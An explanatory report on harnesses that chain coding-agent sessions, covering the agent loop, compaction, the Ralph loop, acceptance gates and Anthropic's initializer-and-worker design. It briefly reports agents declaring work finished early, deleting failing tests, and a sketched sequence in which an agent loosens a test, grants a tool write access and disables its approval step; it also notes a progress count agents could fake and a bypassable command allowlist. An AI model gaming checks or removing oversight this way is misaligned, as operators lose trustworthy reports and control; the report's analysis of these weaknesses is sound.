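# Harnesses that chain many agent sessions into one long task

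## Context windows, sessions, harnesses and episodes

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions and sends back the results. Since mid-2025, developers have given these agents jobs that last hours or days, such as writing a compiler or translating a whole codebase into another programming language. Jobs this long generate far more text than a model can take into account at once, so the harness splits them into many sessions. Each session starts with an empty context and depends on what earlier sessions left behind.

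### One call, and the loop around it

The basic operation is the model call, in which the harness sends a prompt and the model returns a continuation. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness must resend everything relevant each time. The context window is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in one call, counting both input and output.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, does when a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Codex builds the first prompt from its standing instructions, the list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the working directory and, last, the user's request. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to run the shell command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, appends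 the tool call and its output to the prompt, and calls the model again. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model returns an ordinary message instead of a tool call, and control passes back to the user. If the user then asks for a change to the diagram, Codex appends that message to everything so far and starts the loop again.

Resending the history every round makes the total number of tokens sent grow with the square of the number of rounds. If each round adds k tokens, then n rounds send k + 2k + … + nk = k·n(n+1)/2 tokens. With caching, the provider can reuse earlier computation when a new prompt begins with exactly the old one, so the computation needed to run the model grows linearly, as Bolin explains. Caching doesn't change how fast the context window fills.

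The loop is a small piece of software. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents a teaching agent called Ark whose loop takes 18 lines of Python. The loop normally ends when the model outputs the action "finish" and Ark accepts the result, or when it reaches its cap on iterations. Ark also shows that the harness controls what goes into the model's prompt. Each prompt includes the task and the project's instructions, but replaces the full history with the four most recent steps and a short summary of the files read and searches made.

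The model, the harness and the operating system have separate roles that are easy to confuse. In an example from UT Austin's course slides *Coding agent fundamentals*, the model outputs a request to run the project's tests, the harness checks that its policy allows the command, and the operating system runs it. Nothing on disk changes until the harness acts on the request. The test result (2 failed, 14 passed) becomes part of the model's next input.

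Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, define the harness as the software layer between the model and its environment, which excludes the model's weights and the codebase. They concede that the term has no settled definition. They list eight functions of a harness, including planning, context and memory, permissions, verification, and handling retries and timeouts. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, define it similarly, as the layer that makes a stateless model capable of long-running work.

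For long jobs, the harness often consists of a ready-made coding agent, such as Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and an outer script. The agent supplies the loop just described, and the script starts the agent, waits for it to exit and starts it again. A session lasts from when the agent starts with an empty context until it exits. "Run" on its own means everything the harness does from when someone starts it on a task until it stops, however many sessions that takes.

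### When the window fills

Suppose the user from the README example asks the agent to port the whole project to another language. The agent reads a source file, writes a translation, runs the tests, reads the errors, edits the code and runs the tests again. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, a 200,000-token window fills after about a hundred rounds, when most of the project may still be untranslated.

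A context window can also fill much faster. Isabella He (2026), in *Context engineering*, measured an agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that had to compare eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each. This was a research task, but the loop is the same as for coding. The first call used 1,058 tokens of context. The second, after the agent had opened four documents, used 166,043, and the fifth and last used 335,279. File contents made up 96.3% of the total, and the agent had already taken notes on most of them. The run finished because Sonnet 4.6 has a million-token window. With a 200,000-token window, the provider would have rejected the fourth request and the work would have stopped midway, though this is inferred from the same trace and was not tested separately.

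A larger window postpones this but doesn't remove it, because performance can suffer well before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls the contents of its window less accurately as the number of tokens grows. Part of the explanation is that every token in a transformer can attend to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs. Models also see fewer long sequences than short ones in training. Anthropic describes the decline as gradual, and it varies between models.

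Our port has two ways on. (There is also a milder measure, deleting old tool results and leaving a placeholder, which costs no extra model call but doesn't shorten anything else.)

The first is compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary and continues the same session. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. It then receives a shorter list of items to replace the old input, including an encrypted item that people can't read. In Claude Code, as Anthropic described it around the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model summarized its own history. It kept architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, dropped redundant tool output, and continued with the summary and the five most recently accessed files.

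Compaction loses detail. When Isabella He repeated the document task with compaction switched on, a summary of 2,783 tokens replaced the whole conversation, and the next call used only 5,635 tokens. The summary recorded which documents the agent had read and which note it still had to write. Of six facts chosen in advance, the summary included the three central ones but omitted the three obscure ones, all single cells from appendix tables. I think this is weak evidence, because it comes from one run and the check only looked for strings such as "18" and "60", which could appear in a summary for other reasons. Compaction also depended on the large context window here. All eight documents were already in the conversation when compaction ran, so that request would presumably have failed too on a model limited to 200,000 tokens.

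The second way to continue is a context reset, in which the harness ends the session and starts a new one with an empty context and a written handoff describing the state of the work and what comes next. Anthropic compares the two mechanisms in a later post on harnesses for building whole applications. Compaction preserves continuity but doesn't give the agent a clean slate, which matters with models that start wrapping up work early as they near their perceived context limit. This tendency has varied between models. A reset gives a clean slate, but the handoff must contain enough for the next session to pick up the work, and each reset adds latency, token use and complexity.

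In another of Isabella He's tests, a first session read four of the eight documents and wrote its findings to a file of about 3,000 tokens. A second session, asked to compare all eight, opened that file, read only the other four documents and peaked at 172,623 tokens. Without the file, the same session read all eight and peaked at 333,977 tokens. These figures show how much reading the handoff saved, but they don't measure the quality of the comparison.

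In the port, either mechanism would probably preserve the fact that the parser works and the type checker fails three tests. Either could lose the reason why the agent rejected some other design forty rounds earlier. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the general point that these are irreversible decisions, taken before anyone knows which tokens later steps will need. Its remedy is to store the complete record of events outside the context window, so that the harness can fetch earlier parts again. (Confusingly, "session" in that post is the name of the stored record, not of a continuous run of the agent.)

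### What outlives a session

The translated files are safe in both cases because they are on disk, not in the context. Everything that outlives a session in this way is durable state, and passing it to the next session is the handoff in the broad sense. The usual kinds of durable state differ in who writes and reads them.

| Durable state | Who writes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The agent, through its editing tools; people | Later sessions, file by file; the compiler and the tests |
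| Tests | People or earlier sessions | The agent or the harness runs them, and the results enter the context |
| Git history, the record of saved versions | The agent or the harness, at each commit | Later sessions, to see or undo changes; people reviewing the work |
| Task list | A person or a planning session; later sessions mark items as finished | Later sessions, to choose their work; sometimes the harness, to decide whether to stop |
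| Progress file and other notes | The agent, during a session or at its end | The next session, usually before it does anything else |
| Instruction files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | Mostly people, sometimes the agent | The harness, which puts them into the prompt |
| Event log | The harness | The harness, after a crash; people looking for a fault; the model, if the harness allows it |

The model receives an instruction file automatically, but it sees a note only if the session opens it, so harnesses tend to tell each new session to check its notes first. Mistakes also persist, and according to UT Austin's slides, stale instructions mislead every future session. Ark, by contrast, saves none of its memory to disk, so a second execution has no record of what the first one read or tried.

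### Where an episode ends

In reinforcement learning, a model acts in steps and receives rewards, and training makes the behaviour that led to high reward more likely. An episode is the stretch of behaviour over which the rewards count together, from a starting state to a final step T. The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, a discounted sum of the rewards still to come. From step t it is

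G_t = r_{t+1} + γ·r_{t+2} + γ²·r_{t+3} + … + γ^{T−t−1}·r_T

where r is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later than another counts for about 37% as much. A reward after step T doesn't appear in the sum at all, whatever the value of γ.

That cutoff matters for myopic agents, which give no weight to consequences after their current step or episode. If an episode is a single session, an agent that ignores everything after the episode has no reason to sacrifice anything now for what a later session could achieve. The same agent may have good reason to do so if the episode covers a hundred sessions, so calling it myopic is much less reassuring.

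Chaining sessions makes it hard to tell how long an episode is. The port has at least three candidates. One is the model's session, which ends when the agent exits. Another is the harness's run, which may contain hundreds of sessions. The third is the user's task, which can outlast the run. For example, the harness might stop on Wednesday when the budget runs out, and the user might read the code, change the prompt and start it again on Thursday. Ordinary use of a harness involves no training reward, so watching it work can't alone show which of these, if any, is the episode. The episode a developer has in mind may also differ from what Joe Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode, the period over which training actually pushes a model to optimize.

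Harnesses differ in four respects that bear on the question.

- What ends a session? The model may stop requesting tools, the loop may reach a cap, or the harness may cut the session off when the context grows too long.
- What carries over? It may be only the code, or also notes, a task list and a log. Whatever a session leaves out, its successor has to rediscover.
- Who decides that the work is done? In the plain agent loop the model does, by returning a message without a tool call. In a chained run that message may end only the session, while a test suite, a second agent, a person or an empty budget ends the run.
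- What can the next session change? In the document test, the second session edited the notes of the first, which was harmless and useful. A session that can also edit the tests or the task list can change what counts as finished. Gertler and colleagues sketch a worse sequence, in which an agent loosens a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, then switches off the approval step that governed that tool.

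## The Ralph loop: one prompt, repeated with an empty context

The simplest harness for chaining sessions fits on one line. Geoffrey Huntley, a software developer, published it in July 2025 and named it after Ralph Wiggum, the hapless boy in *The Simpsons*. Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, gives this version:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The condition after `while` is always true, so the loop never ends by itself. In each round, `cat` reads PROMPT.md, the vertical bar passes its text to the coding agent, and the shell waits for the agent to exit before starting the next round. The script doesn't record or check anything. According to shiqimei, `claude-code` is Huntley's own alias for the `claude` command. Other agents work too. *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex Horthy, 2026) quotes the July 2025 loop with Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, in place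 of Claude Code.

To run unattended, the agent also has to work without asking for approval. *RepoMirror* (2026), a set of notes on a project described below, gives the command as `claude -p --dangerously-skip-permissions`. The `-p` option makes Claude Code run without its interactive screen and exit when it finishes. The `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option lets it execute commands without confirmation, so the agent can act on a bad decision before anyone reviews it.

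### Three rounds

Suppose the port from the previous section has a `specs` folder, which describes the program's behaviour, and a `fix_plan.md` file, which lists the remaining work in order of priority. The following trace is invented, but its steps come from the prompts Huntley published.

In round one, the agent receives only PROMPT.md. It reads the specifications and the plan, where the top item is the type checker that fails three tests. It searches the code, rewrites the faulty function and runs the type checker's tests, which pass. While working, it also finds that the formatter drops comments. It removes the type checker from the plan, adds the formatter bug, commits the code and the plan to git, and exits.

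The shell starts round two with the same prompt. The new agent has no memory of the type checker. Its plan begins with the formatter, so it fixes the formatter, tests it, commits and exits.

In round three the top item is date parsing. The agent searches for `parse_date`, finds nothing and writes a new parser, although an earlier session had written one called `read_timestamp`. The tests pass, and the project now has two date parsers. Huntley describes this as a common failure, in which a text search misses existing code and the agent concludes that nobody has written it. As a remedy, he adds a line to the prompt that tells the agent to search first and not to assume that a feature is missing.

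The prompt can stay the same because it doesn't name a task. It tells the agent to look the task up in files that each session changes. If P is the prompt, S_n the repository before round n, and ε_n the randomness in the model's output, then

S_{n+1} = F(P, S_n, ε_n)

where F stands for one whole session. P is constant but S_n is not. If a session changes nothing, the next one faces the same problem with only chance to produce a different result.

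### What the prompt has to supply

Huntley's main rule is that the agent works on only one item per round. He assumes about 170,000 usable tokens of context and finds that results get worse as the agent uses more of them. Each round loads the specifications and the plan again, which he admits is wasteful. If they take up 20,000 tokens, a hundred rounds load two million tokens of mostly the same text, but each round still has 150,000 tokens left for its own work. To save more space, the main agent hands searches and test logs to subagents, which have their own context windows and return only a short result.

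Huntley didn't keep strictly to one item per loop. The prompt he published for Cursed, his programming language, asks for the ten most important items and allows up to 500 subagents at once. It allows only one subagent for builds and tests, because hundreds running them at once would give poor feedback. He advises relaxing the limit as a project progresses and going back to one item when the work goes wrong.

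Huntley uses the term "back pressure" for anything that rejects bad code, such as a compiler, a test suite or a security scanner. Stricter checks catch more errors, but slow checks leave time for fewer rounds. Rust's compiler is strict and slow, and he found that models seldom write correct Rust at the first attempt, so he lost time to both slow compiles and extra attempts.

Each session starts with an empty context, so a later session has no record of why a test was written and may delete it when it fails. Huntley therefore has agents write a note next to each test explaining why it matters. He reports that these notes help later sessions decide whether to delete the test, change it or make it pass, but he gives no comparison with tests that lack them.

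The loop also takes more human work than the one-liner suggests. Huntley watched the output for recurring mistakes and adjusted the prompt. Several times he threw away the task list and used a separate planning prompt to have the model compare the code with the specifications and write a new one. Some mornings the code didn't compile, and he had to choose between resetting it to an earlier version and writing new prompts to fix it. At one point the compiler errors alone filled Claude's context window, so he gave them to Google's Gemini, which wrote a repair plan for the loop.

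### What the early projects built

The best-known product of the loop is Cursed, a programming language. The initial request, quoted in Willison's *I ran Claude in a loop for three months*, was for a language like Go with all the keywords swapped for Gen Z slang. Horthy says the loop built it three times, in C, then Rust, then Zig, before Huntley launched it in September 2025. By then it had a standard library and a compiler written in Cursed itself. Willison reproduces sample programs, including a binary search from a set of more than 17 programming exercises.

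These programs are some evidence that the language works, but not that the compiler is complete or reliable. Before the launch, Huntley expected significant gaps and described the repository as full of garbage and temporary files. He also emphasizes that the model could write programs in a language absent from its training data. This seems less surprising because the language was designed as Go with different keywords, so much of what the model had learned about Go should transfer.

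The evidence for commercial work is weaker. Awesome Claude, a site with prompt templates, repeats a claim that someone used the technique to deliver a $50,000 contract for $297 in model fees. The site says the work was "completed, tested, and reviewed", but doesn't identify the client or the software. A sceptical commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, traced the claim to a screenshot of a text message in Huntley's post.

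In August 2025, a team at a Y Combinator hackathon ran Claude Code in loops overnight and reported shipping six repositories. In the forum discussion *We put a coding agent in a while loop* (2025), a commenter quoted the team's figures of about 1,100 commits across all projects, a little under $800 for the model, and about $10.50 an hour for each agent. If the whole sum went on agents at that rate, it paid for about 76 hours of agent time, with one commit for roughly every four minutes of that time. The project list in *simonsays*, the team's tool, includes a TypeScript port of the browser-automation library browser-use and a Python port of Vercel's AI toolkit. Two other entries are clones that the agents wrote from documentation alone.

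The number of commits is weak evidence of whether the ports work. The RepoMirror notes describe the ports as about 90% complete, with people finishing the rest, but don't specify what the 90% measures. One commenter, who had made similar ports with Claude Code without a loop, thought 80 to 90% sounded right. That person had ported the original test suite first, which gives the agent an independent check on the translation. Another commenter objected that using a loop to produce more code that almost works doesn't make the code finished.

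According to a passage quoted in frontpage's copy of the discussion, the team let Claude "improve" a 103-word prompt, which grew to 1,500 words. The agents became slower and did worse work until the team restored the short version. This is one anecdote, and porting suits short prompts because the old code already specifies what the new code should do.

Horthy's own experiment was a refactor, a restructuring of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged. An engineer had complained that the React frontend was messy. Horthy spent half an hour drafting coding standards with Claude and another half hour revising them with the engineer. He then started a loop with a prompt to make the codebase match the standards. Over six hours, the agent wrote a refactoring plan, worked through it and claimed to be finished.

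Here other people did look at the result, and Horthy says their feedback was positive overall. But the rest of the team had kept changing the same code in the meantime, so the two versions conflicted and the refactor was never merged. He concluded that it's easier to rerun the loop on the current code than to reconcile an old result with it. He has since run such loops once a night and merged one small change each morning. Huntley is more cautious and says he would never use the loop on an existing codebase.

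### Bad specifications, no end state, and overbaking

Horthy also tried the loop on a personal productivity tool. He wrote half a page about what he wanted, then had one loop expand it into specifications and another build the program. He read neither the specifications nor the code. The result was poor, and when he went back to the specifications, they were "way off base".

The loop cannot catch errors in the specifications, because the building sessions check the code against them, so wrong code that matches a wrong specification looks correct. Even an attentive operator can miss such an error. Huntley noticed only after a month that his specification for the lexer, the part of a compiler that divides source text into words and symbols, defined the same keyword for two opposing purposes, and the loop had wasted a lot of time as a result.

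A clear end state matters as much, because the agent is told to choose the most important remaining item and will generally name one even if nothing important remains. Horthy advises against using the loop for exploratory work, and warns that people who don't know how they will use or test a program won't know what to do with it once it's done.

Huntley calls the result of running the loop too long "overbaking". In Horthy's example, a project gains support that nobody requested for post-quantum cryptography, which protects data against future quantum computers. Each unrequested feature becomes part of S in the formula above, and the next session may test, document and extend it.

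After finishing the overnight ports, most of the agents also kept working, but they only wrote extra tests or updated their task file to say the work was done. Their additions may have been modest because the original program limits what a port needs to include. The team also reported that one agent, stuck in an infinite loop, used the `pkill` command to terminate itself. Killing the agent's process ends only that session, and unless `pkill` also stops the shell script, the script starts a new agent with the same prompt.

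### The same idea inside one session

In December 2025 Anthropic released an official Ralph Wiggum plugin for Claude Code. It replaces the outer shell loop with a stop hook, a command that Claude Code runs whenever the agent is about to finish. The hook blocks the exit and sends the agent back to work on the same prompt. In the usual form, shown in a template on Awesome Claude, the user lists requirements, tells the agent to output COMPLETE inside a special tag when it has met them, and sets a maximum number of iterations.

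| | Shell loop | Stop-hook plugin |
|---|---|---|
| What ends a session? | The agent finishes its item and exits | The agent outputs the completion phrase, or the loop reaches its cap |
| What carries over to the next round? | Files and git history | Files and git history, plus the conversation, which compaction may shorten |
| Who decides that the work is done? | The person who interrupts the loop | The agent, unless the cap comes first |
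| What can the next round change? | Any file the agent may edit, including the plan and the tests | The same files |

Horthy tested the plugin and was disappointed. It failed in cryptic ways unless he switched off permission checks. Its hook applied to every Claude session in the directory. Deleting the plugin's state file before stopping the loop broke Claude Code in that repository until he disabled the plugin. These are faults of an early release, and Anthropic could fix them without changing the design.

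Horthy's main objection is to the stop-hook design itself. He sees the point of Ralph as dividing work into small pieces with independent context windows, and considers running forever incidental. With a stop hook, the tenth attempt starts with the previous nine in its context, including wrong guesses and long error messages. If the context fills up, compaction loses some information too.

The design suggests a case for keeping the context between rounds, though Horthy doesn't make it. An agent that can still see a failed attempt may avoid repeating it, whereas a fresh agent knows about the failure only if somebody wrote it down. An agent that keeps its context also doesn't have to reread the specifications every round. For a small, tightly connected task, such as a bug that takes five attempts to fix, these advantages could outweigh the clutter. The plugin's cap and completion phrase are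 useful too, although a few more lines of shell script would add both to the original loop.

There is little evidence to settle this. On 1 January 2026 Horthy and Huntley compared the shell loop and the plugin on a livestream, using a side project that Horthy wanted for his own work. Five days later Horthy still hadn't checked which of the resulting repositories, if any, solved his problem. The choice does affect what counts as a session, because the shell loop splits a run into many sessions and the plugin keeps it in one, even with the same prompt and repository.

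### Acceptance gates

In both versions, the decision to stop is unreliable because it is left to either a person who is asleep or the agent that did the work. An acceptance gate is a check outside the agent that must pass before the loop can end successfully.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BenchmarkAnything*, use what they call a Ralph loop to turn open-source programs into benchmarks for simulated processors. After an agent builds a program, the harness tests whether it is a single file with all its libraries included, runs without crashing, and executes enough instructions for a warm-up of one billion and a measured run of 100 million. If a test fails, a repair agent reads the error logs and advises the main agent, which tries again. The loop stops when all three tests pass or it reaches its iteration limit. They use the name loosely, since the main agent receives new advice each round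 and not just an unchanged prompt.

Their complete system, which also tries each program in a simulator, converted 93% of the projects it retrieved into programs that passed the gates. The team assessed the programs' quality as benchmarks separately, by comparing their behaviour with that of SPEC, the standard suite. A program could reach the instruction count by doing pointless work, and the main agent's prompt forbids infinite loops and sleep commands in the script that runs the program.

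A gate can also protect earlier work. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, describes Autoloop, a system that keeps a set of tests across iterations and doesn't allow any existing test to start failing. This prevents an agent from breaking one feature to finish another, at least where the tests cover the first feature. Autoloop is writing most of a TypeScript port of pandas, a Python data analysis library.

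In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) argues that a loop should name the state in which it ended (success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or out of budget) and never count an exhausted budget as success. Macedo hand-coded fifty recipes from a public catalogue of loops and found that 74% named their end states. Half relied mainly on a deterministic check, such as a program's exit code; another fifth on a fixed rule, such as a style checker; and eleven on a model's judgment. These figures describe what people recommend, and the loops they actually run may be less careful.

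### Loop engineering, and how common it is

In June 2026 the practice got a new name, "loop engineering", which comes from Addy Osmani. His *Self-Improving Coding Agents* also puts the Ralph loop at the center of his approach. Within a few days, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said in an interview that his job was now to write loops, and Peter Steinberger, who wrote the agent OpenClaw, told developers to stop prompting agents and design loops that prompt them.

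In *Loop Engineering*, Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026) define loop engineering as designing automated control structures that repeatedly invoke coding agents. A schedule or an event starts each agent, and a condition that a machine can check stops it. They add that a well-engineered loop saves its state, checks results independently of the agent that produced them, limits spending and specifies when a person should step in. Huntley's one-liner does none of this by itself. The definition also covers systems quite unlike Ralph, such as an agent that reviews every proposed change to a codebase. Some developers dismiss the idea as a new name for a cron job, a command that Unix runs on a schedule.

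To find out how common such loops are, Lulla and colleagues sampled 36,710 actively maintained GitHub projects in ten programming languages. Removing duplicates and projects that had disappeared left 36,487. On 19 August 2026 they searched these for files that start any of eight coding agents on a schedule or in response to an event, and for related traces such as state files and regular commits by agents. They excluded workflows that a person had to start each time. The search produced 256 candidates. Claude Code first judged each one, and one of the researchers then checked its judgments against records of what had run.

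That last step was necessary because GitHub had logged 6,290 runs of an issue-sorting workflow in one repository, but the agent hadn't started in any of the runs the researcher checked.

The study confirmed loops in 217 repositories, or 0.59% of the sample. Claude Code was the main tool in 189 of them. Repository events triggered 180 of the loops, mostly for automatic review of proposed changes, while 21 ran on a schedule and 15 were triggered both ways. The remaining loop had run until its workflow broke. The searches found no file in which a loop kept its state from one round to the next, although keeping such a file is a standard recommendation in the practitioner literature and central to Huntley's design.

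The study can't show whether Ralph was rarely used, because a shell loop on a developer's laptop leaves no trace on GitHub unless somebody commits the script. All but one of the 323 files that matched the search for triggers were workflows for GitHub's own automation service. The search for state files covered only each project's default branch, and at least one project kept its loop's memory on another branch. Lulla and colleagues also didn't inspect a sample of the repositories without matches, so they can't say how many loops they missed. The 0.59% is best read as a lower estimate for loops that run on GitHub, most of which review code rather than write it.

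Nor does the study measure whether loops help. Its authors found large claims for them, such as 1,300 agent-written changes a week at the payments company Stripe, but no systematic evidence. They have designed an experiment on goals and feedback but haven't run it yet. (Controlled tests of other loops do exist, and Anthropic has used parallel Ralph-style loops to write a C compiler.)

Coding tools now have much of this technique built in. Lulla and colleagues, citing Gergely Orosz's newsletter, report that Claude Code added a `/loop` command for recurring work in March 2026. OpenAI's Codex added goals that a machine can check for completion in April, and Claude Code, Hermes and other tools added `/goal` commands in May. According to a PIAIC course page (2026), in mid-July Claude Code supplied more of the loop itself, though several features were still in preview, while users of the open-source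 agent OpenCode had to connect a scheduler and other parts themselves. Developers no longer need a shell script to repeat a task or to stop when it's done, but they still have to decide whether each round should start with an empty context.

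## Anthropic's initializer and coding agent: a feature list and a progress file

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Justin Young, 26 November 2025) describes a harness that keeps the repeated loop but gives the first session a different job. It starts from a setup close to the Ralph loop, in which the team ran an agent over many context windows with only a short request, such as "build a clone of claude.ai" (Anthropic's chat website). The agent used the Claude Agent SDK, a library that supplies the agent loop and compaction. Even with Opus 4.5 as the model, the agent didn't build a production-quality web app.

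The agent failed in two ways. Early in a project, it tried to build the whole app at once, which Anthropic calls one-shotting. It often ran out of context partway through, leaving the next session a half-built feature with no notes. That session had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic app to work again. Later in a project, when several features already worked, a new session saw the progress and declared the job done.

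Compaction was available but didn't prevent this, because according to Anthropic it doesn't always pass on perfectly clear instructions. Another likely reason, which Anthropic doesn't spell out, is that a request for "a clone of claude.ai" doesn't specify which features count as complete. Even with a flawless summary of the work, the model still has to decide in the next session how much is missing. In March 2026 Anthropic added that Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early near its context limit, which had made resets essential to this harness.

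The remedy was to have the first session, the initializer, write down everything the finished app must do. Each later session, which Anthropic calls the coding agent and this report calls a worker, then completes one piece and leaves the project in order for the next. The initializer and the coding agent have the same system prompt, tools and harness, and differ only in their first user prompt.

### What the first session leaves behind

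Anthropic released sample code on GitHub as *Autonomous Coding Agent Demo*. A walkthrough on a Japanese site for programmers, Qiita's *【実装編】長時間稼働AIエージェントをPythonで作る*, reproduces the code and both prompts. In this version, the initializer reads a specification called `app_spec.txt` and produces four things:

- `feature_list.json`, a list of at least 200 features with steps for testing each one
- `init.sh`, a script that installs what the app needs and starts its servers
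- `claude-progress.txt`, the progress file, with a summary of the first session
- a git repository, whose first commit records the initial files

It also sets up the project's folders and may start on the most important features if it has room left. The specification in the sample is 21 kilobytes, so the user supplies far more than a one-line request. Anthropic later listed this as a drawback and added an agent to write the specification.

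The feature list is the main answer to both failures. It breaks the app into pieces small enough for one session, and shows later sessions how much is left. For the claude.ai clone it had over 200 entries. Here is one of them, with the wording of the steps shortened:

```
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "New chat button creates a fresh conversation",
  "steps": [
    "Open the main page",
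    "Click 'New Chat'",
    "Check that a new conversation exists",
    "Check for the welcome screen",
    "Find the conversation in the sidebar"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Every entry starts with `passes` set to false, so when an app has only three working features, the list shows about 200 still missing. The initializer's prompt also requires entries about visual style and at least 25 tests with ten or more steps, with fundamental features listed first. Writing the list takes a while, so the script warns the user that the first session may run for 10 to 20 minutes or longer and appear to hang.

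Workers may change only the `passes` field. The prompt forbids them to remove, reword, merge or reorder entries, and calls doing so "catastrophic". The rule is meant to stop an agent from completing the list by deleting features it hasn't built, which would leave no record of them. Anthropic chose JSON for the same purpose, because in its experiments the model was less likely to inappropriately change or overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown one. It gives no figures for the difference, and JSON doesn't prevent such edits. In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two members of Anthropic's Applied AI team, give the same reason for choosing JSON.

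The restriction makes mistakes in the feature list harder to fix. Wilson pointed out that an initializer could list hundreds of features and force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. The worker's prompt has no procedure for handling a wrong entry. Huntley's loop was just as vulnerable to a faulty specification, but Anthropic's rules explicitly discourage the agent from correcting one.

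### One worker session

The following session is invented, but follows the worker's prompt. Suppose 12 of the 200 entries pass and the New Chat entry comes next.

The agent starts with an empty context. It prints the working directory, lists the files, and reads the specification, the progress file and the last 20 git commits. It opens the feature list and counts the entries that still have `passes` at false, which gives 188. (The suggested command shows only the first 50 lines of the list, about four entries of this size, so the agent has to search further down for its next task.)

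It then runs `init.sh` and tests the app before changing anything. Its instructions are to repeat one or two of the most important tests that already pass, because the previous session may have broken something. In Anthropic's clone, this meant opening a new chat in a real browser, sending a message and receiving a reply. Our agent finds that the theme switch has stopped working, so it sets that entry back to false, repairs the switch, tests it and marks it as passing again. Anthropic's argument for testing first is that starting on a new feature would probably make an existing problem like this worse.

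The agent now builds only the New Chat button. Anthropic found that working on one feature at a time was critical to stopping the agent from attempting too much. Like Huntley's one-item rule, this saves context, and it leaves less unfinished work for the next session if the current one fails.

The agent controls the browser through Puppeteer, a tool that lets programs click, type and take screenshots. It goes through the five steps in the entry and checks how the page looks. Anthropic added this requirement because Claude tended to mark features as complete too early. It would run unit tests, or send requests to the server with the `curl` command, and miss that the feature didn't work for a user. Anthropic reports that browser tools improved performance dramatically, since the agent could find bugs that weren't apparent from the code alone. However, Claude couldn't see the browser's own alert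 boxes through Puppeteer, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

When the test succeeds, the agent changes `passes` to true, commits the code with a descriptive message and updates the progress file. The new note might read:

```
Session 14
Done: New Chat button, tested in the browser
Fixed: theme switch had stopped working
Known problem: long titles overflow in the sidebar
Next: rename a conversation
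Status: 13/200 passing
```

The git history records which lines changed. The progress file adds what a commit may not contain, such as a problem the agent noticed but didn't fix, or what it would do next. The status line repeats what is in the feature list, which the initializer's prompt makes the authority on what needs to be built. Anthropic considers the progress file and the git history together the key to letting a new session quickly understand the state of the work. In later work, Prabaker and Wilson recommend two documents. One is a timestamped log of what the agent tried, which bug came up, what the fix was and whether it worked. The other is a description of the repository that the agent keeps up to date.

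The session should end in what Anthropic calls a "clean state", meaning that the code is fit to merge into the main branch, has no major bugs, and is orderly and documented enough for a developer to start on another feature without tidying up first. Frequent commits also help, because the agent can return to a working version after a bad change.

This setup produces many short sessions. According to the README on GitHub, each coding session takes 5 to 15 minutes, so 200 features at one per session would take between 17 and 50 hours. The Qiita walkthrough includes estimates of one or two features per session and a total cost of $50 to $200 with Claude Sonnet or $200 to $800 with Claude Opus, but it doesn't describe a measured run.

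### What the prompt requests and what the harness enforces

The worker's prompt is full of capital letters and words like "mandatory". The sample code does not enforce most of the prompt's rules, so they depend on the worker following them.

| Rule | In the sample code |
|---|---|
| Start each session with an empty context | Enforced: the script creates a new client every time |
| Keep to the project folder | Enforced: file permissions and an operating-system sandbox |
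| Use only approved shell commands | Enforced: a hook checks each command against a list |
| Work on one feature per session | Requested |
| Change only the `passes` field | Requested: the agent can write to the whole file |
| Test in the browser before marking a feature as passing | Requested: the script never runs the tests |
| Commit the code and update the notes | Requested |

The enforced rules mostly protect the computer. The hook allows `pkill`, which terminates programs, only for development processes such as `node` and `vite`, and allows `chmod` only to make a file executable. But the list of approved commands is weaker than it looks because it includes `node`, which can run any JavaScript the agent writes, including code that starts other programs. The sandbox therefore has to provide much of the protection.

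The harness has no comparable protection for the record of progress. After each session, the script prints a line such as "Progress: 45/200 tests passing". It counts the entries with `passes` set to true, so the number reflects what the agents wrote in the file, not actual test results. An agent that marked all 200 entries as passing without building anything would get a perfect score. The prompt also forbids using JavaScript to bypass the user interface in browser tests, but the harness gives the agent a Puppeteer tool that executes JavaScript in the page.

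The stop condition is also looser than the description suggests. In Prabaker and Wilson's account, another session begins if unfinished features remain. The code reproduced on Qiita has no such check. At startup the script prints that it "will run until completion", but the loop ends only when it reaches an optional cap on iterations or somebody interrupts it. A worker that wrongly declares the project finished therefore ends only its own session, and three seconds later the script prepares to start another. This protects reasonably well against premature completion, but it also means that the loop continues after every feature on the list has passed, and the prompt still asks each new session to work on an unfinished one.

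A smaller problem is that the script can switch prompts too early. At launch, it checks whether `feature_list.json` exists and uses the initializer's prompt if it doesn't. After that first session it always uses the worker's prompt, even if the session crashed before writing the list. Restarting the script fixes this, because the check runs again. The same check lets the user resume an interrupted run with the original command, since everything the harness needs is on disk.

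### How good the evidence is

Anthropic's evidence is its own experience, mainly with the claude.ai clone. The November post includes no controlled comparison and doesn't report how many times the team ran the harness, how many of the 200 features worked in the end, or what a run cost. The team used the initializer, the list, the notes, the one-feature rule and the browser tests together, so readers can't tell which of them contributed to the reported improvement. It's also not entirely clear which model the team used. The November post names Opus 4.5 when it describes the failures, but according to the March 2026 post the harness used Sonnet 4.5, which is also the default in the sample code.

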